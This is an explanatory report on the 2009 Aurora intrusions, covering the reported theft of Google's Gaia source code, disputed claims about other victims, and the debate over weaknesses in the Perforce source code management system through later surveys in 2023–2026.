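# Source Code Management Systems as the Target of the 2009 Aurora Intrusions

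## What a source code management system is and what happened in 2009

Operation Aurora is the security company McAfee's name for a series of intrusions into corporate computer networks in the second half of 2009. Google made them public in a blog post, *A new approach to China* (2010), reporting that its intellectual property had been stolen and that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted. Over the next three months, other reports added that the intruders had gone after the systems in which some of these companies kept their source code, the text that programmers write and other software turns into working programs.

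A source code management system (SCM) is software that stores a company's source code with its full history and controls who may read or change it. The terms "software configuration management" and "version control" refer to much the same thing. Most of the public argument about Aurora concerned one SCM, Perforce, which Google used and which McAfee found at many of the victims. People who studied the case have disagreed over whether Perforce's weaknesses mattered or whether the intruders needed only the access that ordinary developers already had. They have also disagreed over whether the intruders came to copy code or might have changed it. Both disputes are relevant to AI laboratories, which have both code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to protect.

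### One edit, from repository to release

Google's broadly simple setup in 2009 illustrates how an SCM works. The company kept its code on one central server running Perforce, a product of Perforce Software, and engineers' computers connected to it over the company network. According to Perforce's *System Administrator's Guide* for version 2009.1, a Perforce server stores the files users submit in directory trees called depots, Perforce's term for repositories. It also stores metadata, a set of database files that record the history and current state of everything in the depots.

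Suppose an engineer wants to fix a bug in a calendar program that shows some appointments on the wrong day. She cannot edit the repository directly. She specifies which part of it she needs, and the server stores that specification in its metadata. She then runs a command that copies the current version of those files to her machine. The server does not control what happens to this working copy. She can read or search it without contacting the server again, and so can anyone else who controls her machine.

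Before she edits a file, she marks it as open, and the server adds it to its list of opened files so colleagues can see who is working on what. She fixes the bug and tests the program on her own machine, so nobody else's code has changed yet.

When she is satisfied with the edit, she submits it. The server checks that her account may write to that part of the repository and that nobody has submitted a newer version of the file in the meantime. If somebody has, she must first reconcile the two versions. The server then stores the new version and gives the submission a number, under which it records her user name, the time and her description of what she did. This numbered submission is called a change, or a changelist in Perforce. A change may cover many files, and the server accepts all of them or none, which Perforce (2010) described as grouping updates into "atomic changes". For example,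 if an engineer renames a function that forty files use, nobody should receive a version in which only some of those files have the new name.

The earlier version of the calendar code stays in the repository. Anyone with permission to read the file can retrieve any past version, compare two versions, or see whose change introduced a line. Many companies also require a second engineer to approve a change before it takes effect, a rule called two-person review. An SCM can help enforce this rule if the company chooses to adopt it.

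To get her correction to the calendar's users, the company needs a build system, the machines and scripts that turn source code into the programs it runs or ships. The build system copies the source from the repository as it stood at a chosen change number, translates it into instructions that a computer can execute, runs tests and produces a finished program. The company then releases the program by installing it on its own servers or sending it to customers. Customers of commercial software usually receive only the finished program and cannot easily read what went into it, so they depend on the company to know.

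### Google's Perforce server

Some 8,000 Google engineers had access to one Perforce server holding about 600 gigabytes of data, according to a paper by Google employee Rick Wright cited in the IT magazine CIO. *Still All On One Server*, a 2011 Google paper, described the company's Perforce server as the busiest in the world and its repository as among the largest in any SCM. These claims are Google's own, and outsiders could not easily check them. Google relied on a single Perforce server for more than ten years before replacing it with a system it wrote itself.

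An engineer who could connect to the server did not necessarily have permission to read everything on it, and CIO did not report how much of the 600 gigabytes a typical engineer could open. It also did not divide the total between current code, old versions and metadata. The figures do show that a great many people, spread over many offices, had a legitimate reason to connect to one machine.

### Why a single store attracts intruders

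A central store lets developers find the current version of all the code and read a colleague's code instead of guessing what it does. When several products share faulty code, one person can fix it for all of them. George Kurtz, then McAfee's chief technology officer, told CIO that SCMs exist to let people in many countries work on the same code. He meant this as a warning, since each of those people is a possible way in for attackers.

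The same qualities help an intruder. Without an SCM, he would have to search hundreds of personal machines for fragments of a program, unsure which were current. The repository has the whole program in order, with descriptions of each change and the names of the people who understand it. His traffic also looks ordinary, because engineers routinely copy source code from the server.

Source code is also small relative to its value. Copying all 600 gigabytes on Google's server would take a little over thirteen hours at a steady 100 megabits per second. An intruder interested in one program would need only a tiny part of that data.

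An intruder with access could do two kinds of harm. The first is theft, which means copying code or files without permission. This is a loss of confidentiality. The original stays in place and nothing stops working, so the company may find out only if it kept records of who read what. Stolen code is useful to competitors and to attackers, who can study it for faults to exploit in the finished product.

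Alteration means changing code, builds or models without permission, a loss of integrity. The intruder might plant a back door (a hidden way into the program) or a logic bomb (code that does damage when some condition is met), possibilities that CIO mentioned. The company's own build system would then put the planted code into a product and send it to customers. In announcing its findings, McAfee wrote that the intruders "could siphon out source code or, worse, modify and add code", in a post that the blogger djtechnocrat (2010) reposted in *Operation Aurora*.

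Stealing source code requires only read permission, and an intruder who finds a working copy on an engineer's machine may not need the server at all. Altering code through the SCM requires write permission and leaves a record, since the server logs every submitted change under a user's name. If the intruder uses an engineer's account, however, the change is logged under the engineer's name, so the record is weak evidence of who made it. The intruder may also avoid the record altogether by tampering with the build system, which alters the finished program without changing the repository.

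Developers normally need permission to both read and change code. An intruder who takes over a developer's account can therefore copy code and, unless a rule such as two-person review prevents it, change it. So knowing that an intruder reached a repository is not enough to determine what they did there.

### The intrusions

Alex Stamos, a partner at the security consultancy iSEC Partners, investigated the intrusions with several of the victims. Stamos (2010) wrote in *“Aurora” Response Recommendations* that the intruders typically persuaded an employee, often in an overseas office, to visit a malicious website. At Google, the lure was an instant message to an employee in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*, which drew on reporting by *The New York Times*. The website exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer for which no patch was available yet,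 so even a fully updated machine was exposed. It installed a program that let the intruders control the machine from outside, giving them a foothold in the company's network.

The first machine the intruders entered seldom held what they were after. They collected passwords from it, including those of administrators, and used them to move to other machines on the network, often logging in the way employees did. Their final target varied from one victim to another, and a source code repository was one of several possibilities. The number of victims is uncertain. Google wrote of at least twenty other large companies. Stamos wrote that Google had notified over thirty and that over a hundred might have been targets, though he could not tell how closely the attackers in all those attempts were related to Google's intruders. Google detected the activity on its own network in mid-December 2009.

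### How the repositories came into the story

In a statement on 12 January 2010, Google reported "the theft of intellectual property" but did not specify what kind. The phrase can cover source code, designs or business documents. In April, Index on Censorship, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, observed that Google had still given no more detail.

iSEC Partners released its recommendations on 17 February. They were advice to companies that had found no sign of infection, and most of the text deals with Windows networks, logging and remote access. The repository appears once in the description of the intrusions, in a list of things that the intruders might do after gaining control, alongside entering the systems that run a company's services, taking data that the victim hosts and searching internal websites. Stamos had seen several cases from the inside, which gives the remark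 some weight. He did not say which companies had lost code, or how many.

McAfee focused on the repositories in a paper on protecting SCMs, published on 3 March during the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting in San Francisco. The paper used Perforce as its example and listed a number of flaws in it. Kurtz and his colleague Stuart McClure presented the findings at the conference. In the announcement that djtechnocrat reposted, McAfee concluded that "in several cases" the intruders had made "precision strikes" to gain access to SCMs by taking over the machines of people who used them. The announcement described what the intruders "could" do with that access, but Kurtz told CIO magazine that in some cases they had downloaded code to places outside the victim company's firewall. McAfee was in a position to know because it had investigated the intrusions, but it also sold security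 products, and its announcement did not tie the claim to any named victim.

Perforce responded the next day, 4 March. It had received a preliminary version of the findings the week before and planned to follow McAfee's recommendations. Perforce accepted that hackers seeking intellectual property would target its product because customers stored that property there. But it said that no one had shown that the flaws played a part in the intrusions, and pointed out that, by McAfee's own account, the intruders had come in as legitimate users. As the vendor, Perforce had an obvious interest in that reading, but it and McAfee agreed on the most important point for this history, that the intruders had used real employees' identities to get at the code.

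On 19–20 April, *The New York Times* reported that the intruders had stolen source code for Gaia, Google's internal name for the program that signs users in to its services. Unlike the February and March publications, the report tied the theft to a particular program at a particular company. It relied on an unnamed source, "a person with direct knowledge of the investigation", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*. Google refused to comment, according to Index on Censorship.

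## What the intruders reached at Google, Adobe and other companies

Google's losses are the best documented of any Aurora victim's. Most of what the public knows about them comes from Markoff's *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (2010), a *New York Times* article about the Gaia password system that relied on an unnamed source.

### The Gaia theft

Gaia lets people enter a password once to use Gmail, Google's business applications and almost all of its other web services. Google's employees also signed in through it. Google had described the program publicly only once, at a technical conference four years earlier, so outsiders had little information about how it worked.

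When the Google employee in China clicked the link in the instant message, the intruders gained access to that person's computer. They went on to the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and eventually gained control of a repository the developers used. They copied the Gaia source code to computers owned by Rackspace, a Texas company that hosts other companies' websites. Markoff could not establish where the code went after that. The attack on Gaia took less than two days in December 2009.

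Markoff did not explain what the two days covered. If they ran from the instant message to the copying, the intruders had very little time to work out which of Google's thousands of engineers wrote Gaia. They seemed to know the developers' names, and tried those people's work computers first. Markoff wrote that the intruders had access to Moma, an internal directory with detailed information about each employee's work, and may have used it to find particular people.

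The Moma directory could only help someone already inside Google's network, so it does not explain how the intruders chose the employee in China if that person was their first way in. Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* listed several theories from January 2010: the intruders might have searched the public web, controlled a major router that carried Google's traffic in and out of China, or had help from an insider. Branigan (2010) reported in *The Guardian* that Google was looking into whether its staff in China had helped, apparently as a routine part of its inquiry. The suspicion came from two unidentified people who spoke to Reuters.

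*The Washington Times* (2010) reported that the intruders spent months collecting personal details of company executives from sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn, then sent them links that seemed to come from someone they knew. This preparation could well have come before a two-day raid. The two newspapers differ on the targets, however. *The Washington Times* described executives with high-level access to data, while Markoff described the programmers who worked on Gaia.

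Stealing Gaia's source code is different from stealing users' passwords, because the code contains the instructions for signing users in, while records of their passwords are stored in a database. Markoff wrote that the intruders did not appear to have taken Gmail users' passwords.

### How much rests on one person

Markoff attributed the loss of Gaia, the two-day raid and the instant message to his anonymous source. He gave no source for the intruders' use of Rackspace, their access to Moma or their knowledge of the developers' names. All of this may have come from the same person, but readers cannot tell whether that person worked for Google, the government or an outside security firm.

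Markoff's wording is also loose in places. He writes in one passage that the intruders could "gain control of" a repository, and in another that they gained access to the repositories that held the program. Only the first clearly suggests write permission, and whether they could have altered Gaia depends partly on that difference. He also did not name the software that ran the repository. Google kept its code on a single Perforce server at the time, so the Gaia code was presumably there, but this is an inference from other sources.

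Other outlets repeated the story within days without finding a second source, so the number of articles about Gaia does not show how strong the evidence is. Some also changed the story. CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System* opened by describing "an attempt to hack" the password system, although Markoff had reported a successful theft. Infosecurity Magazine quoted him as writing that nobody knew whether the software had moved on from Rackspace, when he had written that nobody knew where it had gone. The Register's *Cyberattack lifted Google password system code, says report* added that the employee in China was using Microsoft's Messenger program, a detail it also credited to the *Times*.

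### What Google confirmed

On 12 January, Google confirmed the theft of intellectual property but gave far more detail about email. It had evidence that one of the intruders' main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and it believed they had failed. They appeared to have got into two accounts, where they could see subject lines and account information such as the creation date, but not the contents of any message.

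Google also reported that outsiders had routinely read the accounts of dozens of other activists in the United States, China and Europe. It said the account holders had most likely fallen for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords) or had malicious software on their own computers, and it described these cases as independent of the attack on its network. In a separate post to business customers that day, *Keeping your data safe* (2010), Google said it believed the incident had not affected Google Apps, its set of business applications, or related customer data.

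Google executives declined to discuss the new details in Markoff's April article and told him that their January statement had dealt with the matter. The company had given the Senate Intelligence Committee a classified briefing in March, but a person familiar with the testimony told Markoff that Google had not described the stolen software there either.

These refusals are not denials, and Google's behaviour is consistent with the report. After the intrusions, it tightened security at its data centres and on the connections between its services and its users' computers, and it kept using Gaia under the name Single Sign-On. But this is weak evidence about Gaia in particular, because Google would probably have done much the same if it had lost any other important program.

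### McAfee's claims about other victims

Claims that the intruders had taken source code from several companies began to circulate in January. Dark Reading's *Chinese Spy Agency Behind Google Cyber Attack, Report Claims* describes a blog post in which Kurtz wrote that McAfee was taking part in the investigation and that Google had probably lost source code. According to an extract on the website History of Information, unnamed sources told the technology site CNET that the intruders had stolen source code from some of the more than 30 Silicon Valley companies they had targeted.

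Kurtz made a firmer claim on 3 March, when CIOL's *Google China hackers stole source code* reported him as saying that the intruders had stolen source code from several of their victims. He also believed that they had breached at least 30 companies, and perhaps as many as 100. Two days later, SiliconIndia's *Google China hackers stole source code* (2010) credited the same report to Reuters. Despite their shared headline, neither article reports Kurtz saying that Google had lost code.

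The figure of 30 to 100 is an estimate of how many companies the intruders broke into. Kurtz said only that "several" had lost code. Reports also differ on the number of break-ins, partly because people were counting different things. Google's figure of at least twenty was for companies that intruders had "similarly targeted" but not necessarily broken into. IT World Canada's *Juniper, Symantec investigating after Google attack* cited unnamed sources for a figure of 34 companies hit. Markoff wrote of more than two dozen other compromised companies.

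Some of the uncertainty comes from how Google found the other victims. According to IT World Canada, Google discovered a server that the intruders used to send instructions to the machines they had taken over, and identified other companies from the information on it. Google might have missed a company whose machines took instructions from a different server.

The intrusions may also have been less alike than the name "Aurora" suggests. Investigators at other technology companies told Markoff that they saw similarities to the attack on Google but also significant differences, including in the software the intruders used. At one well-known Silicon Valley company, they found signs of intrusions going back more than two years. At Google, the intruders got from an instant message to a repository in two days, but the other companies may have lost their code in a different way.

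Reports also differ on whose computers the intruders targeted. CIOL described the targets as a small number of employees who "controlled" the SCMs, which suggests administrators. In CIO magazine's account of McAfee's findings, they were engineers and technical staff more generally, and at Google they were the people who wrote one program. Administrators can usually read more of an SCM than ordinary engineers can, so the choice of target would affect how much code the intruders could take.

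McAfee declined to identify its clients, so reporters had no company to ask. One report, CRN's *RSA*, did mention Google, paraphrasing Kurtz as saying in a conference talk that SCMs at "Google and others" lacked adequate security. His remark concerns how well Google protected its code and does not establish what the intruders took.

### What the companies said about their own code

Adobe announced an incident on the same day as Google. According to eWeek, Adobe had learned on 2 January of a coordinated attack on network systems managed by Adobe and other companies. Adobe had "no evidence" that the attack had compromised sensitive information, including customer, financial and employee data, and expected the full investigation to take quite some time. iTnews' *Adobe hit by Chinese Google attack* (2010) quoted a later Adobe statement that the two incidents "appear to be related" because of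 their timing, though Adobe could not yet confirm this.

Adobe's January announcement did not mention source code, but probably covered it, because the list of data ended with "any other sensitive data". Adobe had told investors that it protected source code as a trade secret in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. Even so, finding no evidence after ten days of looking did not show that nothing was missing. Some press reports missed this distinction, including CRN's *Rackspace Server Also Hit In Google Attack*, which reported Adobe as saying that no sensitive information had been compromised.

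Some security experts believed that the intruders had got in by sending PDF files that exploited a flaw in Adobe Reader, but Adobe said it had no evidence of this. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Clearing some things up about Adobe* (2010) traced the idea partly to the similar wording of the Google and Adobe announcements. Its author admitted making the same guess and noted that nobody had produced a PDF file from the attack.

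Later accounts have nonetheless treated Adobe's code as within the intruders' reach. *Operation Aurora*, a catalogue entry by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software, suggested that the intruders "could have access" to the SCMs of many companies, including Google and Adobe. Adobe's January statements do not support anything stronger than that possibility. Adobe did disclose a theft of source code in October 2013, in a separate breach that also exposed the details of 2.9 million customers. Romero and Larose (2013) reported that the stolen code included ColdFusion, a tool for building web applications, and the Acrobat family of products. The 2013 disclosure is not evidence of what happened at Adobe in 2009.

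Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, revealed less. A spokeswoman wrote that Juniper had recently learned of an attack "against a number of companies", that it was investigating, and that it did not disclose details of such investigations. IT World Canada concluded that Juniper had stopped short of admitting it was hacked. In *Juniper confirms cyber attack after Google case*, Reuters reporters Ando and Finkle took the same statement as confirmation that Juniper was a victim. IT World Canada's reading is closer to the wording, since Juniper did not place itself among the companies attacked. Juniper did not mention code, and it did not discover unauthorised code in its own products until years later.

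Other companies that the press named as possible victims also disclosed little. The security company Symantec told IT World Canada that it was investigating, as it did with all threats. Yahoo would not say whether it had been a target, and the aerospace company Northrop Grumman did not comment on specific attacks.

Intel disclosed an intrusion in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2010), in a passage on intellectual property theft. It described a "sophisticated incident" in January 2010, around the time of the one Google had reported, but did not say whether the intruders had taken anything. An Intel spokesman told reporters that "the only connection is timing", according to The Independent, and Google would not say whether Intel was on its list. CIO and CRN still named Intel as a victim of the Aurora attacks. Intel also warned in the filing that it might be unaware of an incident "or its magnitude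 and effects", and the same warning applies to every company here.

Akamai, whose servers deliver web content for other companies, gave the frankest account, though it came nine years later. In *9 Years After*, Andy Ellis (2019), then its chief security officer, wrote that the intruders had taken over a domain administrator account, which can manage the computers across a company's network. They could then enter any system, including the one they were after. He thought Akamai was lucky because the specific data they were looking for did not exist. He did not explain what that data was, so his account shows how far the intruders could go inside Akamai but not whether they wanted its code.

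The day after Google's announcement, Rackspace wrote on its blog that it was "a very small part of this situation". It said that the attack had compromised one of its servers, now disabled, that its customers' data had not been compromised or altered, and that it was helping Google and the other companies investigate. It did not mention its own source code. The post gives Markoff's article some independent support because it showed, three months earlier, that the intruders had used a Rackspace server. It does not confirm that the Gaia code passed through that machine.

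### Who made each claim

Many of the claims about stolen code come from people who were in a position to know but whom outsiders could not question. The companies' statements are easier to attribute but contain much less information about code.

| Claim | Who made it | How they were placed to know | Did the company confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders stole intellectual property from Google | Google, January 2010 | Its own investigation | Yes, without specifying what they took |
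| They stole the source code for Gaia | One unnamed person, to Markoff | Direct knowledge of the investigation | No; Google declined to comment |
| They copied the code to computers at Rackspace | Markoff, giving no source | Unclear | Only in part; Rackspace confirmed a compromised server, not what was on it |
| They may have used Moma to find Gaia's developers | Markoff, giving no source | Unclear | No; Google declined to comment |
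| Several victims lost source code | Kurtz of McAfee, to CIOL and others | McAfee had investigated some of the intrusions | No; McAfee named no clients |
| Intruders breached 30 to 100 companies | Kurtz, to CIOL | An estimate from someone involved in the investigation | No; most victims never acknowledged an attack |
| Intruders could have reached Adobe's SCM | The Cloud Native Computing Foundation | A later summary of public reports | No; Adobe had "no evidence" in January 2010 of any loss of sensitive data |
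| Juniper was a victim | Ando and Finkle | Their reading of Juniper's statement | Not clearly; Juniper confirmed an investigation and did not mention code |
| Intel suffered an attack at about the same time | Intel | Its own security staff | Yes, but it denied any connection to Google's beyond timing |
| Intruders could enter any system at Akamai but did not find the data they wanted | Ellis | Akamai's chief security officer | Yes, though he did not say whether the data was code |

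## The view that Perforce was the weak point

Kurtz's claim that several companies lost source code does not explain how the intruders got from an employee's computer to the repository. McAfee offered an answer in its March 2010 paper, *Protecting Your Critical Assets*, which used Perforce as an example to argue that companies had defended their SCMs poorly.

### McAfee's argument

McAfee assumed that a determined intruder would eventually get into a company's network. Kurtz illustrated this at the RSA Conference with a video in which he combined the browser flaw used in Aurora with a flaw in Windows to take over a machine running Windows 7 and Internet Explorer 8. The Aurora intruders were known to have exploited only older computers. Their method worked against Internet Explorer 6, and Microsoft had said that later versions had protections against it. Microsoft had patched both flaws by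 the time of the conference. A web design company's blog copied CNET's report on the session under the title *McAfee* (2010).

A company that cannot count on keeping intruders out needs an SCM that can withstand an intruder who gets in. Kurtz thought few companies had one. CRN quoted him as saying that many organisations had tight security around their financial systems but left their intellectual property "broadly accessible". He said they would be broke if they guarded their money the way they guarded their source code. McClure told CNET that SCMs tended to be among "the most open systems we have inside an organization".

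The comparison with money is imperfect because a company can restrict its payroll to the few people who need it, while thousands of engineers may need the repository every day. McAfee's case is therefore strongest for weaknesses that a company could fix without getting in its engineers' way, which include most of those McAfee reported in Perforce.

### Four weaknesses in Perforce

Reporters who covered the paper picked out four main weaknesses. CIO listed unencrypted passwords, accounts that anonymous users could create, and a server program with more rights than it needed. The fourth, which McClure described to CNET, was that an intruder could impersonate another user just by knowing that person's user name.

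Perforce sent passwords across the network in a form that anyone who intercepted them could read. CIO reported this as true of passwords in general, while CNET paraphrased McClure as saying that it was true of many of them. An intruder who controlled a machine through which an engineer's traffic passed could copy her password when she logged in to the server, then later log in as her. Because he would need that position on the network, one compromised laptop would not expose everybody's password.

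An intruder could collect more than passwords. In a May 2025 security guide, Perforce warned that an attacker can intercept the contents of files and the descriptions of changes on an unencrypted connection. An intruder could then gather source code as engineers copied it, without logging in. Encrypting the connection closes this weakness, and Perforce now says setting it up takes only a few minutes. Encryption does not help if the intruder controls the engineer's own computer, where he can record her password as she types it.

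Perforce could also create an account for anyone who connected under a name it did not recognise. The harm depended on the new account's permissions. According to Perforce's 2025 guide, administrators often leave the default permissions alone, which can give every user write access to every file. On such a server, an intruder could read the whole repository and submit changes to it without an employee's password. Administrators can close this weakness by turning off automatic account creation. Giving new accounts as few permissions as possible also helps, since it limits the damage if an intruder gets an account some other way.

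McClure told CNET that he could assume a person's identity in Perforce "strictly by knowing a user name, which I can figure out." The likely explanation is Perforce's security level, a number an administrator sets to control how strictly the server checks users' identities. At level 0, the default, users did not need passwords, according to a 2021 edition of the manual page *Server security levels*. At that level, anyone who gave an engineer's user name could get that engineer's access.

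User names are easy to find. Companies often build them from employees' real names, and a Perforce server in its default configuration listed its users to people who had not logged in. The intruders at Google reportedly also had the Moma directory.

Higher security levels close most of this gap by requiring strong passwords and, at the stricter settings, tickets, which are temporary credentials that the server issues after a user logs in. But if a new account had no password yet, anyone who knew its name could set the first one. Perforce's manual notes that this was possible even at levels that required passwords. Perforce now has a setting that lets only a superuser set a new account's first password.

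The remaining weakness was that Perforce ran on Windows as a background service with system-level rights, which gave it almost complete control of the computer. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that outsiders could take over legitimate users' sessions because vulnerable installations ran with these rights.

System-level rights make other flaws much more serious, though they do not let an intruder in by themselves. An intruder who finds a way to run commands through Perforce runs them with the same rights as the service. He can then copy the repository's files directly from the server's disk, regardless of Perforce's own permissions, or edit the records of who changed what. Running Perforce under an account that can reach only the files it needs limits what an intruder can do with such a flaw, but does not fix the flaw itself.

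Computable also mentioned that attackers who hacked a developer's machine could easily reach the source code on it, which no server setting can prevent.

The four weaknesses would have mattered most to an intruder who had taken over the computer of someone without access to the code. For example, he might control the laptop of a sales employee who has no Perforce account but can connect to the server. He may be able to read the code from that laptop if the server still has its default configuration, but if an administrator has secured the server, the intruder must find an engineer's machine or password. The weaknesses help an intruder much less if he controls the computer of an engineer who can read the code, because he already has her access.

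### The flaws in the public catalogue

On 5 March, two days after McAfee published its paper, seven flaws in Perforce appeared on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of security flaws. Most of them differ from the weaknesses above. The table is based on the descriptions in CXSecurity's *Vulnerabilities for 'Perforce server'*.

| Entry | What an intruder could do | What he needed first |
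|---|---|---|
| CVE-2010-0929 | Crash the Perforce service | A connection to the server |
| CVE-2010-0930 | Trap the service in an endless loop | A connection to the server |
| CVE-2010-0931 | Crash the Perforce service | A connection to the server |
| CVE-2010-0932 | Crash Perforce's FTP server, a separate program for transferring files | A connection to that program |
| CVE-2010-0933 | Create files elsewhere on the server's disk | A Perforce account |
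| CVE-2010-0934 | Run operating-system commands on the server | A superuser account |
| CVE-2010-0935 | Become a superuser | An account on a server where nobody had set permissions |

Four of these flaws only let an attacker stop a program from working, which would be useful for sabotage. An intruder who wants to copy code unnoticed has no reason to crash the server that holds it.

CVE-2010-0935 is more serious. Perforce keeps its permissions in a protection table, which is empty on a new server. Until someone runs the command that fills it, every user has a superuser's rights, and whoever runs it first can decide who keeps them. Perforce designed the product this way because somebody has to set up a new server before any permissions exist. Perforce documented the behaviour, and MITRE's *CVE-2010-0935* (2010) cites the company's manual as confirmation. An administrator closes the hole by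 setting permissions as soon as the server is installed.

*CVE-2010-0935* (2010), a page from Croatia's national computer security team, CERT.hr, gives the flaw a severity score of 4.6 out of 10. The score is based on the assumption that the intruder needed an account and that the attack was hard to carry out. CVE-2010-0934, which let a superuser run operating-system commands, scores 7.1 in OpenCVE (2010), even though an intruder needed more rights to use it.

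The scores rate each flaw separately, but an intruder could have combined the flaws. On a Windows server running the 2008 version of Perforce with an empty protection table, anyone with an ordinary account could become a superuser and then run commands with system-level rights. If the server also created accounts for strangers, an intruder would not have needed an existing account. This worst case for Perforce supports McAfee's complaint about the default configuration, but it is unlikely on a server that hundreds of engineers use every day, since someone would normally have set permissions to keep them out of one another's projects.

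The CVE entries do not independently confirm McAfee's findings, and McAfee may not have been their source. In *Perforce*, a post to the Dailydave mailing list on 4 March, the security company Intevydis (2010) wrote that it had tested Perforce 2008.1 about two years earlier. It had already released some of the bugs it found through its product Vulndisco. Six of the seven CVE entries concern the same version of Perforce, and MITRE's record for the seventh cites Intevydis's post and does not mention McAfee. The entries are therefore probably based more on Intevydis's work than on McAfee's paper, although publicity around the paper prompted the post.

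Other researchers had found Perforce easy to break before Aurora, which gives McAfee's case some support. But the first two bugs in Intevydis's post are a crash and an endless loop, so their availability in 2008 does not show that the intruders had a ready-made way to steal code from Perforce in 2009.

### How many victims used Perforce

Perforce's weaknesses could only have helped the intruders at companies that used it. CRN paraphrased Kurtz as saying that Perforce was one of the most common SCMs found in many of the Aurora attacks, and that its bugs had let the intruders reach source code easily. McClure told CNET the same day that he could not say whether the companies McAfee knew to be victims used Perforce.

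A few explanations could reconcile the two statements. McClure may have known but been unable to discuss clients, since McAfee did not identify them. He may not have known, in which case Kurtz either had better information or was speaking imprecisely. CRN did not quote Kurtz directly on this point, so it may also have turned a remark about how common Perforce was in general into one about the victims.

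McClure's other remarks to CNET suggest McAfee was relying partly on inference. He said people targeted this kind of software at a number of companies "all the time", so it was "safe to say" it would have been a target in Aurora. He also said McAfee's work on Aurora had made clear that repositories were a target, and that Perforce was "the first one we turned to". This explains why McAfee tested an SCM but does not establish that Perforce was the SCM most victims used.

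Even so, several victims probably used Perforce. Google said it did. Perforce quoted McAfee's paper as saying that Perforce had thousands of customers, including the largest companies in the Fortune 1,000, and many of the reported victims were large technology companies. Many victims might have used Perforce even if no intruder needed one of its flaws.

Later writers have sometimes failed to distinguish between the existence of flaws in Perforce and their use in the attacks. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue entry on Aurora concludes that, to get into the SCM, the attacker "most likely exploited" the flaws that McAfee detected. McAfee's tests showed only that the flaws existed, as Perforce pointed out in its reply, and Stamos told CIO that the intruders had no need of them.

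Markoff's account of the theft at Google suggests that the company's server required more than a user name for access. The intruders began with a computer in China, then took over the computers of developers in Mountain View before they reached the repository. If the server had accepted any user name without a password, they could probably have used a developer's name to copy Gaia directly from the computer in China. However, the server may have had this weakness without the intruders knowing, or Google's network may have prevented the first computer from connecting to it. The inference also depends on an anonymous source's version of events.

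### What McAfee tested

McAfee examined the free version of Perforce, which was offered to people trying the product. According to Perforce, this version came with its security features turned off, which caused many of the weaknesses. The tests are good evidence about Perforce's default configuration but weaker evidence about a large company's server, which an administrator had presumably configured.

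However, Perforce's defence does not rule out McAfee's argument. Christopher Seiwald, Perforce's president and chief technology officer, said that the product had several security levels "that most of our customers take advantage of". He gave no figure, and "most" implies that some customers did not use them. Perforce also reminded customers to turn the security features on, which suggests it was not sure that they all had.

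McAfee had not compared Perforce with its competitors either. McClure told CNET that the company had not analysed SharePoint or Documentum, which businesses also use to store valuable documents. Computable reported that McAfee planned to test other SCMs, including IBM Rational, Microsoft's Visual SourceSafe and Concurrent Versions System. Datamation nonetheless described the paper, in a short catalogue entry, as exposing flaws in "some of the most popular SCMs". McAfee's results from one product cannot show whether Perforce was more or less secure than the alternatives.

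Datamation's entry also puts much of the blame on SCMs "that were not properly secured", which shifts part of the responsibility from Perforce to its customers. This reading of McAfee's case is easier to defend than the claim that bugs in Perforce let the intruders in. An open server can result from both a careless default configuration and a customer who leaves it unchanged, and McAfee's advice applies to both.

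McAfee had a commercial interest in companies taking the problem seriously, since it sold security software and intrusion response services. That interest is a reason for caution about its broader claims, especially where it named no victims. It matters less for the list of weaknesses, because Perforce disputed their relevance to the attacks without denying that they existed.

### Perforce since 2010

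Perforce had planned to follow McAfee's recommendations, and over the years it gave administrators more ways to secure their servers, but it was slow to change the default settings. In the 2021 manual, eleven years after McClure described the problem, the security level still defaulted to 0, so a new server did not require passwords unless an administrator changed the setting.

In December 2023, Microsoft reported four new flaws in the product, by then called Helix Core. The company had reviewed the software's security to protect its game studios, most of which used it. Three of the flaws let someone without an account crash the server. The fourth, which received the maximum severity score of 10, let someone without an account run commands on the server with system-level rights.

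The most serious flaw came from the same design choice as CVE-2010-0935. Every user was still a superuser until an administrator set permissions, and Microsoft found that this included anonymous remote users. A superuser could run programs on the server, which Microsoft had installed with its default options. Under those options it still ran with system-level rights, as McAfee had complained in 2010. The two scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so the increase from 4.6 to 10 doesn't directly measure how much worse the problem had become. But the 2010 score covered only the step to superuser and assumed that the intruder had an account, while Microsoft showed what someone without an account could do on a server in its default state.

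Microsoft saw no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an attack. The configuration of its own internet-facing servers had protected them from the worst of the flaws, which fits Perforce's argument that careful customers were safe. In November 2023, Microsoft found more than 1,000 Perforce servers that outsiders could connect to over the internet. The true number was probably higher, because Microsoft checked only Perforce's default network port, which administrators often change. Perforce released fixes on 7 November, about ten weeks after Microsoft reported the problem.

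In a larger survey in the spring of 2025, the Australian security researcher Morgan Robertson found 6,122 Perforce servers on the public internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Unsecured Perforce Servers Expose Sensitive Data From Major Orgs*. On 72% of the servers, anyone could read source code without logging in, through a built-in account called "remote" that Perforce had enabled by default so that one server could fetch files from another. On 21%, at least one account had no password, so an outsider could change files as well as read them. About 4% had an unprotected superuser account, which could give an outsider control of the whole system.

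A stranger could have read the code on roughly 4,400 servers and written to it on 1,300. The owners included game developers, universities and manufacturers. Robertson contacted more than 60 of the organisations. The more sensitive cases included a regional defence contractor, several medical technology providers and a company that makes banking software.

When Robertson published his results in April 2026, 2,826 of the servers were still active at the same addresses. Anyone could still read source code on 1,525 of them, or about 54%. The fall from 72% suggests some improvement, but more than half of the original servers were no longer active at their old addresses. Their owners may have secured them, moved them or stopped using them, and the two percentages don't show which.

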